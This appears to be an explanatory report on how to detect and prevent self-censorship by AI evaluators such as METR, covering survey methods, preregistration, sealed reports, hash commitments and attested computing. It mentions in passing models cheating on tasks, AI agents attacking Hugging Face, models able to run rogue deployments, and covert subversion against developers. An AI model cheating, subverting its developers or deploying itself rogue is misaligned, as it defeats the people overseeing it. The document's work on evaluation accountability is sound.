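Researchers could survey evaluators' staff about their own conduct. If asked directly, many would deny having softened a finding, because an honest answer could embarrass them or their employer. A list experiment avoids this problem because no one has to answer the sensitive question directly.

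The researcher divides respondents into two groups at random. The first group sees a list of harmless statements and reports only how many are true, without saying which. For evaluators' staff the statements might be:

- I have worked on an evaluation that missed its deadline.
- I have tested models from at least three developers.
- I have presented results at a conference.
- I have worked on an evaluation of biological risks.

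The second group sees the same four statements and a fifth: "I have weakened or left out a finding to protect future access." Someone in that group who answers "three" has not revealed whether the fifth statement is one of the three. Because the groups are random, they should agree with the harmless statements equally often on average, so any difference comes from the fifth:

estimated share = average count in the second group − average count in the first group

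Suppose 20 people respond in each group, and their counts average 2.0 in the first group and 2.3 in the second. The difference of 0.3 means that an estimated 30% of respondents have softened or withheld a finding.

The error depends on how much the counts vary within each group. Suppose they have a variance of 1.00 in the first group. If the fifth statement is true of 30% of people, and is unrelated to the others, it adds 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to the variance in the second. The standard error is then:

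√(1.00/20 + 1.21/20) ≈ 0.33

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 65 percentage points, on either side of the estimate, from −35% to 95%. A share cannot be negative, so the survey would have narrowed the true figure only to between 0% and 95%. The estimate would have to reach about 65% before the interval excluded zero.

Asking the same 40 people directly would give a margin of error of about 14 points if they all told the truth. The list experiment's margin is more than four times as wide because the harmless statements add so much random variation. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 1,700 respondents, probably far more than have ever tested an unreleased frontier model.

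Surveying every evaluator would not solve the problem either. If the 40 respondents were the only evaluators, truthful answers to a direct question would have no sampling error, but the list experiment's margin of error would shrink only from 65 points to about 64, because most of its error comes from which people happen to see which list.

A researcher could reduce the margin somewhat by choosing harmless statements that are rarely true of the same person, so that most people's counts are similar. Cutting the variance in the first group from 1.00 to 0.25 would reduce the margin to about 37 points. But the more predictable the counts are, the less privacy the list gives. If the four harmless statements would lead everyone to answer "two", anyone in the second group who answered "three" would have admitted to softening or withholding. Anyone who answered "five" would also have admitted it,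 because all five statements would have to be true. In a team of six, colleagues might also know enough about each other to work out who gave a particular answer.

The method also assumes that people count honestly and that the fifth statement doesn't change how they treat the other four. A nervous tester might report a low number to be safe, which would make the estimate too low. Another version gives everyone two different lists and adds the sensitive statement to the first list for one group and to the second for the other, so each person contributes to two estimates. If the errors in the two were unrelated, averaging them would reduce the original margin from 65 points to about 46. An estimate of 30% would still be compatible with anything from zero to 76%.

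## Why self-censorship is so hard to prove

A survey of evaluators' staff could at best estimate how many of them have softened or withheld a finding, not which reports they changed. Anyone who accuses a particular evaluator of censoring itself in a particular report faces a more general obstacle:

1. Proof requires knowing what the evaluator would have written if its future access had been secure.
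2. Nobody observes that other report.
3. The few people who could describe it have promised secrecy or have other reasons to keep quiet.
4. An evaluator that is cautious for good reasons can produce the same text.

If all four premises hold, nobody can prove self-censorship from public reports alone.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of softening, so it is hard to reject for a single report, but it matters less for groups of reports. Economists never learned what S&P would have said about any one bond under different incentives, but they could estimate the average effect. Courts also settle questions about what would have happened otherwise, helped by rules such as SB 53's on who must prove what after an employee is dismissed. No such rule applies to evaluators' reports, so critics and defenders can each demand that the other side prove its case.

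Premise 2 is strictly true, but an early draft can come close to the missing report if the evaluator wrote a strong version and weakened it later. That draft would show roughly what readers lost. If the evaluator chose the milder version before writing anything, no such draft exists.

Premise 3 is the easiest to weaken, because contracts and laws cause much of the silence. METR's confidentiality policy has six levels and covers funding and relationships with developers as well as unreleased models. An employee who thought a relationship had influenced a report might therefore have to reveal two kinds of restricted information to explain why. The premise is also not entirely true, since METR has described some of its own restraint, though without the examples an outsider would need to reconstruct a missing sentence.

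Premise 4 is strongest for broad judgments about risk. Cotra describes the science of loss-of-control risk as "nascent" and notes that it has no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Evaluators in this field should often be tentative. The premise is weaker for a simple count, such as cheating in 16 of 100 tasks. It is also weaker for a pattern across many reports, because honest caution should apply equally to developers whose cooperation the evaluator doesn't need.

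### Questions that nobody asks

An evaluator that softens or omits findings to avoid a developer's objections may leave no record of doing so. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during publication review. Readers would see the same statement whether the team wrote freely and Anthropic had no objection, or the team left out everything it thought Anthropic might veto. Nothing suggests that the team left anything out for that reason. The review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so the team may have had little to leave out.

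Expecting a developer to react badly can also affect an evaluation before there are any findings. Suppose an evaluator lists 30 items of data it would like from a developer, then deletes two because it expects the developer to resent the request. If it had asked for them and the developer had refused, an email would record the refusal, and the evaluator might have the right to tell readers about it. Because it never asked, there is no refusal, redaction or draft. There is no finding either, so the evaluator has withheld nothing under the definition used here, and its report on the remaining 28 items can be completely candid.

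The number of redactions in a report is a poor measure of the developer's influence. An evaluator that correctly guesses what the developer will object to, and leaves it out beforehand, gets fewer visible redactions than one that guesses wrong.

### Who gets invited, and how few there are

Developers can also influence what the public reads by choosing their evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes that outside evaluations typically happen when a developer opts in or pays for them, and that developers largely control who does the testing.

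Suppose developers start with five blunt evaluators and five mild ones, and each year renew access for 60% of the blunt ones and 90% of the mild ones. After three years, the blunt share would fall from 50% to about 23%. Public reports would be milder on average, even though no evaluator had softened its findings. Comparing each remaining evaluator's early and late reports would show no change, because the shift would come entirely from blunt evaluators losing access more often.

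It is unclear whether developers choose evaluators this way. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, which has good reason to take misbehaving models seriously because OpenAI's agents had attacked it. A developer that wanted only mild evaluators would also probably not have kept METR after its critical review in May. But outsiders cannot see which evaluators a developer decided not to approach.

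The field is also very small. At least ten organisations are publicly known to have access to frontier developers: METR, Apollo, Redwood, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio, Faculty, Pattern Labs, and the US and UK government institutes. METR lists twelve model evaluations done in partnership with a developer. With its reviews of developers' safety reports, its studies inside companies and its incident investigation, the total is about 23 reports since March 2023.

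With so few reports, even a fairly good detection method would produce mostly false accusations. Suppose METR had softened three of the 23, and a method caught half of the softened reports but wrongly flagged a tenth of the candid ones. On average, it would flag 1.5 softened reports and 2 candid ones.

Possible witnesses also tend to know the people they would be accusing. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

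### What it took to detect a chilling effect on Wikipedia

Legal scholars have faced the problem of the missing counterfactual for decades. A chilling effect occurs when fear of a law or of surveillance deters people from doing something they are entitled to do. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, quotes Frederick Schauer, an early theorist of the idea, who admitted in 1978 that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". Daniel Solove argued that if courts accept people's word that they were chilled, anyone can claim it, but if courts demand further evidence, people will often be unable to produce it.

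Penney looked for evidence in Wikipedia's traffic. In June 2013, news organisations began publishing Edward Snowden's disclosures about surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Penney took 48 Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a government monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "car bomb", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. They had more than 81 million views in total. Penney then fitted this model:

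views = β₀ + β₁ × (months since the start) + β₂ × (1 from June 2013, otherwise 0) + β₃ × (months since June 2013) + error

Here β₂ measures a sudden change in June 2013, and β₃ measures a change in the trend afterwards. This method is called an interrupted time series. Existing trends don't distort the result as long as they would have continued in a straight line.

| Articles | Sudden fall in June 2013 |
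|---|---|
| All 48 terrorism-related articles | Over 30% |
| The same articles without the one on Hamas | Just under 25% |
| The 30 that raised the most privacy concerns | 26% |
| 23 on domestic security | 19%, or 7% after a statistical correction |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

Penney excluded the article on Hamas because its traffic had soared during two wars in Gaza. Without it, monthly views rose by about 41,000 each month before the disclosures and fell by about 26,000 each month afterwards. Subtracting Wikipedia's general 15% fall leaves a drop of about 10 percentage points, twice the 5% that an earlier study found for sensitive Google searches.

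Penney also looked for evidence of motive by surveying 415 internet users, who were not the readers whose visits Penney had counted. They rated the topics from 1 to 5. On average, they thought reading about the topics was fairly unlikely to lead to trouble with the government (1.95), but were somewhat more likely to avoid them if they knew the government was watching (2.62).

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised Penney's careful method but noted that the study counted only desktop views, at a time when people were gradually switching to phones. That shift could explain some of the decline, but it doesn't obviously explain a sudden fall in one month.

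The harshest criticism came after Penney offered the work as expert evidence in a lawsuit by Wikipedia's parent organisation against the NSA, in *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018). The US Justice Department paid the statistician Alan Salzberg to respond. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), he objected that the model assumed a single break in June 2013 instead of using the data to estimate when the changes occurred. Of the 48 articles, 35 had reached their highest monthly traffic before May 2013. Salzberg also argued that the comparison articles were poor controls because they had not followed a similar path before the disclosures, and that data up to 2018 showed no long-term decline.

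The dates of the peaks are a weaker objection than they seem, since an article could have its busiest month in 2012 because of a news event and still lose readers in June 2013 because of the disclosures. The *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) makes a stronger objection. The articles' combined traffic peaked in April 2013 and was already falling in May, before the disclosures. The Boston Marathon bombing in April might have drawn extra readers to articles about terrorism, in which case part of the June decline was interest returning to normal. According to Salzberg, Penney replied that combining the articles was appropriate because the question was about the overall effect.

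Penney had a known date, several comparison groups and millions of page views, but the evidence was still suggestive, not conclusive, and it could not identify any individual reader who had stayed away. There is much less to work with when studying AI evaluators. Wikipedia records every visit, so a drop can be measured against the usual level, but nobody knows how many unwelcome findings a normal evaluation should produce.

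### Why private doubts surface late and together

The economist Timur Kuran studied a related difficulty in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. For example, people who privately dislike a government may support it in public because everyone else seems to, and each person's support makes it harder for the next person to object. Kuran used this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

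The same mechanism could operate among evaluators' staff. Suppose ten people at various organisations each know of a softened finding, and each will speak publicly only after a certain number of the others have done so:

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

In a group of ten, one person speaks, but the other nine stay silent because each is waiting for at least two others to speak first. If one of the people waiting for two leaves the industry and then needs only one other to go first, that person speaks too. That makes two speakers, which is enough for the next person to speak, and eventually all ten do.

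Before the change, an outsider would have seen one complaint and nine silent colleagues, and would have seen the same if the complaint were simply mistaken. Former staff may stay silent whether or not they have something to report, so their silence is only weak evidence either that nothing happened or that there is a hidden problem.

When many people speak up at once, their accounts are not fully independent. Kuran pointed out that after public opinion turns, people can falsely claim to have opposed the old regime all along. Similarly, once doubt becomes respectable, a tester who was comfortable with a mild report might remember having had doubts. Emails and drafts from the time would help show who had doubts when the report was written.

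### When suspicion becomes untestable

There are good reasons to think evaluators soften very little. Hard findings bring them attention and credibility, and help them attract donations. Four developers cooperated with METR's May 2026 study, which still concluded that AI models had the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments, and 80,000 Hours called the study a landmark for that conclusion. Developers also gain little from the support of an evaluator that nobody trusts.

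These incentives favour some hard findings more than others. Brinsa points out that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in September 2026 that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and had called on the industry to slow down. Two months later, METR found that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's research, which was alarming but also supported Amodei's argument. A finding that Anthropic had been careless would be a better test of METR's willingness to offend a partner.

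Some suspicions cannot be tested at all. A critic might take a mild report as a sign of softening and a harsh one as an attempt to buy credibility for later leniency. Probability theory rules this out, because the average of the beliefs a person expects to hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the belief they hold now. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 40% chance that an evaluator softens its findings, and a 70% chance that its next report will be mild. If a mild report would raise the critic's suspicion to 45%, a harsh report has to lower it to about 28%:

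0.40 = (0.70 × 0.45) + (0.30 × 0.28)

It would be a mistake to treat every disclosure of restraint as proof of worse restraint elsewhere, while also treating other evaluators' silence as a sign of guilt. Gyges praises METR's candour and denies its independence, but does not make this mistake. The argument rests on METR's social ties, its small staff and Anthropic's power to revoke its authority. METR's disclosures are direct evidence of the ties, and the argument would be weaker if those facts changed. It also doesn't require METR to have softened anything.

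Defenders of evaluators can also make their position untestable by treating every mild report as honest caution and the lack of leaked drafts as proof of integrity. Penney quotes the legal scholar Leslie Kendrick, who pointed out that it is difficult to show that nobody was chilled, too.

Several observations should lower a reasonable person's belief that an evaluator softens or withholds findings.

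| Observation | How much it should lower suspicion | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator publishes a finding that contradicts a partner's public statement | Somewhat | Yes, when METR challenged Anthropic's claim that its speed-up was below a factor of two |
| The evaluator is equally severe about developers whose cooperation it doesn't need | Somewhat | METR has too few comparable reports to tell |
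| A private report or early draft becomes public and matches the published version | A good deal | Not for METR's private reports |
| Several former staff who are free to speak, and no longer need work in the field, say they saw no softening | A good deal | Not publicly |
| The evaluator's reports become no harsher after it gains guaranteed access | A good deal, if it has similar evidence before and after | No evaluator has had such a guarantee |

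METR plans to assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Before the assessment is published, critics and defenders could each write down which findings would change their minds. For example, a critic might agree to become less suspicious if METR reports a serious fault in the run that OpenAI had not already disclosed.

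## Ways to make omissions verifiable

Self-censorship is hard to prove partly because nobody kept the right records. An evaluator and a developer could agree before testing starts to keep them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information about AI systems rarely shows whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings. The possible remedies range from a paragraph about the contract to special hardware. Each makes some omissions visible, or at least riskier, but none can reveal why an evaluator left something out.

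### Publishing the terms of access

The easiest measure is for an evaluator to publish what it was allowed to see, for how long, and who could change or block its report. Jurkovic and colleagues did this for METR in October 2026. They opened their review by explaining that they had started before Anthropic announced employee-like access and did not have it themselves. They also disclosed Anthropic's veto and said that the company's feedback had led only to minor wording changes, clarifications and an improvement in methodology.

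Such a statement shows the limits on the evaluation's scope and the developer's powers over the report's text, but not how the developer used those powers in conversation or which permitted questions the evaluator avoided.

Publishing the contract itself would be better than a summary. In autumn 2026, for example, readers had two accounts of what Anthropic could redact, one limiting it to agreed categories of information and the other allowing it to redact anything non-public. Brundage and colleagues also want standardised terms of engagement, mainly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. If most contracts used the same terms, an unusual veto would be easier to notice.

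### Marking every cut

A redaction summary statement gives an overall account of what the developer removed. It is more useful if each cut also has a marker giving the kind of material, its approximate length, the reason for removing it, and any conclusion that depends on it. For example, if a developer removed "16" from the finding that a model cheated in 16 of 100 tasks, the marker might read: "The developer removed one figure as confidential, the number of tasks in which the model cheated. Our second conclusion depends on it."

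METR, the main user of these statements, still decides which cuts were important enough to describe. Marking every cut would remove that discretion but make the report more cluttered.

Someone also has to check that the markers are accurate. METR compared the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report and confirmed that the public version indicated the redactions accurately. A second evaluator could do the same for METR's reports, but no such arrangement is public.

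Markers show only what somebody cut from a finished text. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. Even so, METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. Anthropic had summarised this evidence rather than including it and redacting it. Likewise, an evaluator that censors itself leaves no marker, because the finding was never in the draft that the developer reviewed.

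### Registering questions and thresholds

Preregistration means depositing a dated plan before testing starts. The registered plans in the US drug regulator's files let researchers spot missing and rewritten antidepressant trials. An AI evaluator's plan could name the model version, the tasks, the number of runs, the rule for counting cheating, and the conclusion that would follow from each range of results.

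Suppose an evaluator registers a plan to run 100 hard tasks, report them separately, and call cheating common if the rate exceeds 10%. If it finds cheating in 16 of those tasks, but then averages the hard tasks with 300 easy ones or writes that it "cannot rule out" cheating, readers can see that it departed from its plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. If METR had registered a counting rule in advance, readers would have known which estimate it meant to treat as its main result.

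Apollo has taken a step in this direction. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI lists four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not incentivise subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

When Apollo publishes its two reports, readers can check whether it has addressed all four items on its list. But the list has no thresholds, so Apollo will have to decide later how strong a test must be, or how much of the reasoning must be detectable. A plan must also be public, or at least held by a third party, unlike the internal thresholds that OpenAI said it had registered for gpt-oss.

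Thresholds are difficult to set in such a young field. Cotra points out that companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. A rigid plan would also sacrifice one of the main advantages of working inside a developer, the ability to pursue unexpected findings. Medical researchers deal with this by labelling unplanned analyses as exploratory, and AI evaluators could do the same. Registration would then expose dropped tests and shifted thresholds, but it would not reveal that an evaluator had withheld an unexpected finding or left awkward questions out of the plan.

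### Sealed reports

An evaluator could deposit its full report with a regulator or another third party before the developer reviews the public version. The third party would compare the two and publish a short verdict, such as "the public version omits nothing important" or "the public version states two findings more weakly". Readers would learn whether findings had been left out or softened without seeing any secrets.

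If the evaluator deposited a sealed copy of its report with a third party before publication review, comparing that copy with the published report would expose redactions and softening made during the review. The comparison would miss anything the evaluator had already toned down in the sealed copy. It would also fail if nobody read the deposits, or if the holder had its own reasons to please the developer. A government institute that needs developers to lend it unreleased models is therefore a worse choice of holder than a regulator that can demand information by law.

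Existing proposals are similar but have different aims. In their September 2026 paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could send a government body a "tailored, largely unredacted report" when a developer has left a particularly serious concern unresolved. Officials would learn about the danger, but a report written for them after a dispute doesn't record what the evaluator would have published before the dispute. Brundage and colleagues would give full audit reports to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. Board members owe duties to the company, so they are unlikely to tell the public that an auditor was too lenient with it.

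Developers that sign the EU's code of practice send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models. They attach available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality duties allow. Developers could deposit sealed reports this way, but the code doesn't ensure that they will, because the attached reports may be just the public versions.

### A right to publish dissent

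An organisation has to agree on one text, which may be milder than some of its staff would like. A right to dissent would let any team member attach a short statement to the report, as judges do when they disagree with a ruling. This is most useful if the team has to state in every report whether anyone dissented, because otherwise readers can't tell a united team from one whose dissenters kept quiet.

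Evaluators have disclosed differing views among their staff only informally, as when Cotra gave a blunter personal view of Anthropic's progress than METR's official one. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing unresolved disagreements alongside the findings, but seem to mean those between the evaluator and the developer.

A signed dissent exposes softening only if someone on the team objected strongly enough to sign it, so it would not reveal a finding that the whole team agreed to drop. The developer could presumably redact the dissent too, so the contract would need to let dissenters at least say which conclusion they reject.

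### Committing to test records

Cryptography lets an evaluator prove later what was in its files on a certain date, without revealing the contents at the time. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work backwards from a hash to an unknown file.

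Suppose an evaluator has run four tests. It would commit to the results as follows, with H standing for the hash function:

1. It saves a record of each run, containing the model version, task, settings, transcript and grade. It adds a long random string to each record, because otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short record, hash the guess and see whether it matched.
2. It hashes each record, which gives h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
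3. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair: h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄).
4. It hashes the two results together to get a single hash, the root: H(h₁₂, h₃₄).
5. It publishes the root and the number of records, somewhere that fixes the date, before the developer sees a draft.

This structure is called a Merkle tree, after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. The root reveals nothing about the tests, but the evaluator can no longer change, add or remove a record without someone being able to detect it.

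Now suppose a dispute arises over the third test. To prove that its record was in the tree, the evaluator reveals the record along with h₄ and h₁₂. Anyone can then calculate:

h₃ = H(record 3)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

If the answer matches the published root, the record was in the tree when the root was published. The reader learns nothing about the contents of the other three records. The proof stays short as the tree grows, because each extra layer doubles the number of records the tree can hold and adds only one hash to the proof. A tree of 100 records needs at most seven extra hashes per proof, and a tree of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR analysed after the Hugging Face attack would need at most eleven.

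Readers can also use the root to check whether a published set is complete. If the evaluator releases records 1, 2 and 4 and calls them the full results, readers can see that there should be four records, and they can't reproduce the root from those three. If record 3 contains a dangerous hacking method, the evaluator can publish its hash, h₃, instead. Readers can then reproduce the root, and the hash marks a redaction that the evaluator can't omit without readers noticing.

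Commitments are more powerful if an inspector can demand to see some of the hidden records. Suppose an evaluator publishes a grade for each of its 100 runs but keeps the transcripts closed, and it has marked 12 of the 16 cheating runs as clean. An inspector picks 20 records at random, the same share that engineers re-measured in the Gujarat pollution study. The probability that none of the 12 is among them is:

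(80/100) × (79/99) × … × (69/89) ≈ 5.7%

The inspector therefore has about a 94% chance of opening at least one mislabelled run while seeing only a fifth of the confidential material. This assumes that the inspector recognises cheating in a transcript, and people sometimes disagree about what counts as cheating.

An evaluator could also hash its draft report, together with a random string, before the developer's review. If a former employee later leaked the draft and the string, a journalist could confirm that the draft was the genuine version from that date. But hashing the draft doesn't oblige anyone to produce it, so the contract has to say who may demand it and when.

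Web browsers rely on Merkle trees in Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that makes it hard to secretly issue a false security certificate for a website. No AI evaluator is publicly known to use Merkle trees for its test records. They would suit embedded assessments well, because an evaluator could publish a root even if the developer does not let it take transcripts out of the building.

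### Tests that never took place

A commitment cannot reveal a test that nobody ran, because such a test produces no file to hash. Suppose an evaluator skips the 100 hard tasks because it expects the results to annoy the developer, and runs only the 300 easy ones. Its tree contains 300 genuine records, all of them are published, and every proof succeeds. An evaluator that had never thought of the hard tasks could have produced the same root, so no calculation on the root can distinguish the two evaluators.

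Preregistration fills part of this gap. If the registered plan included the hard tasks, readers can compare it with the tree and ask why those tasks are missing. If neither included them, only someone who knows the subject well enough to expect them will notice.

An evaluator could also run a test and leave its record out of the tree. For example, it might run 130 tasks, discard 30 embarrassing results and commit to the other 100. Publishing a new root every day would help, because the evaluator would have to decide what to discard before it had seen the overall pattern. The developer's usage logs might also reveal the omission, since they would show more traffic than 100 runs could explain. The developer has little reason to report the mismatch, but a regulator with access to both the logs and the evaluator's records could.

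A commitment proves that a record existed on a certain date, but not that the record is true, because an evaluator could invent a transcript and hash it.

### Attested computing

Attested computing makes it harder to pass off invented results as real. Some processors contain a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which is designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. The processor hashes the program loaded into this area. The program then hashes the model and the tasks, runs the test and records the result. The processor signs a statement containing the hashes and the result, using a key that its manufacturer vouches for. A reader who trusts the manufacturer can confirm which program ran, which model and tasks it used, and what result it recorded.

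Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) developed this idea for AI safety tests in *Attestable Audits*. Their design lets an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. They built a prototype and used it to run standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta has published. This shows that the method can work, but running it on the largest unreleased models, which are spread across many chips, would take much more engineering.

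If the signed statement recorded cheating in 16 of 100 tasks, publishing it would expose a claim of 4 as false. The developer also could not substitute a better-behaved model without changing the model's hash, though readers would need to know which hash belongs to the model customers use. Attestation doesn't stop an evaluator from discarding a bad run and publishing a later one. Preventing this would require every signed statement to go straight into a committed log.

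The hardware can also be compromised. In October 2025, security researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access to a server extract its secret keys and forge attestations, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. Developers, or the cloud companies they pay, have that access, so the test machine might have to be in a building that neither the developer nor the evaluator controls.

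Attestation also covers only what a program can calculate. METR bases its most important conclusions on interviews, internal documents and judgment, and attestation cannot show that "low risk" was a fair summary of that material. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly. Attestation could prove which instructions the AI received, but readers would still have to trust the AI's summary.

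### What the standards require

Four recent documents set out how evaluators and developers should work together. Two are AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, and METR's approach to working with companies, published in October 2026. The other two are non-binding proposals, one by Charnock and colleagues and one by Brundage and colleagues. The Forum also endorsed embedded assessments in 2026 and outlined conditions for them, which Charnock and colleagues summarise.

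| Document | Editorial control | Disclosure of omissions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, as Charnock and colleagues summarise them | The evaluator keeps full editorial control and avoids significant commercial ties and payments that depend on the outcome | The evaluator discloses conflicts of interest; the summary mentions no rule on marking omissions |
| METR's approach, as applied in November 2026 | METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information | METR may disclose whether the developer made redactions, and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted material |
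| Charnock and colleagues | The evaluator keeps editorial control; the developer may correct facts and has a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | The evaluator states whether redactions are material to its conclusions |
| Brundage and colleagues | The company may correct factual errors but must not unduly influence conclusions | Reports state their scope, reasoning and level of assurance; the public may get only a summary or a redacted version |

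All four favour editorial independence in some form, but they differ in how much the developer can remove. Full editorial control does little to protect a report if the developer can redact all the evidence, because nobody can then check the evaluator's conclusion. A narrower right to redact offers more protection. Charnock and colleagues compare their limits on redaction with those proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, which would let a developer remove security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential information. "Commercially sensitive" could cover most of what an evaluator learns inside a developer.

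Charnock and colleagues propose the most extensive reporting. They want detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a published response in which the developer says which recommendations it will adopt and explains any important refusals. They also list an exit clause, which would let the developer block the findings, as a way to encourage participation. That clause would be hard to combine in one contract with the guarantees against blocking publication that they rank as a higher priority than longer reports.

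Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can provide. They treat the first as the best of current practice and a baseline for frontier AI, and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them, though less so at the second, where they have deeper access. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels infeasible for now, for technical and organisational reasons.

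These levels measure how far the auditor has to trust the developer. They don't address softening, because an auditor could rule out any deception by the company and still give the public a mild report to keep its access. The paper's proposed "auditor of auditors" is more relevant to that problem. It would be a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would also be well suited to hold sealed reports and inspect committed records.

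### Leaks, hazards and refusals

Each additional copy of a full report is one more that someone could steal. METR (2026) treated its two security incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. In one, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. A depository holding sealed reports on every leading developer would attract more capable attackers than these.

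Charnock and colleagues argue that embedded assessments can reduce the risk of leaks, because evaluators read sensitive material on the developer's premises and devices. They also mention placing evaluators' notes in escrow with a neutral party. Keeping everything on the developer's machines protects its secrets, but it also leaves the developer in control of the evidence that could show what the evaluator left out. Commitments help because the root can be made public while the records stay inside, and records altered later would no longer match it, although the developer could still delete them.

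Detailed reports and open test records could also reveal attack methods and test questions that evaluators have good reason to keep secret. Evaluators can reduce these risks by publishing the plan's rules and a hash of the questions, and by showing hazardous transcripts only to an inspector. Some harm is harder to avoid, because an attacker can learn that a method exists even from a marker reading "method for disabling the monitor removed".

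The most serious drawback is that a developer may refuse to take part. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are AI developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when that is. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that sharing documents can also create legal risk. Courts may be able to compel disclosure of incident reports and board minutes once an outsider has them. A rule could make most developers more candid but drive away the one with the most to hide, leaving the public with less information about that developer than about the others.

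Brundage and colleagues argue that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. This is a good argument for giving evaluators access but a weaker one for publishing their findings, because buyers and security testers usually report only to their clients. Brundage and colleagues also propose that governments make audits a condition of some public contracts, so that developers who refuse would lose business.

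Legal requirements would be a stronger answer, and Charnock and colleagues cite two. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models, though signing is voluntary. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety framework rules. A developer under such a law can't avoid outside scrutiny, but it can still choose a milder auditor unless the law also controls who appoints the auditor.

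Developers would find some of these measures harder to refuse than others. A developer can plausibly object that a sealed report contains trade secrets. That objection doesn't apply to a root, which reveals nothing about the records beneath it. The developer's lawyers might still object, because a future court would know from a published root and record count exactly how many files to ask for.
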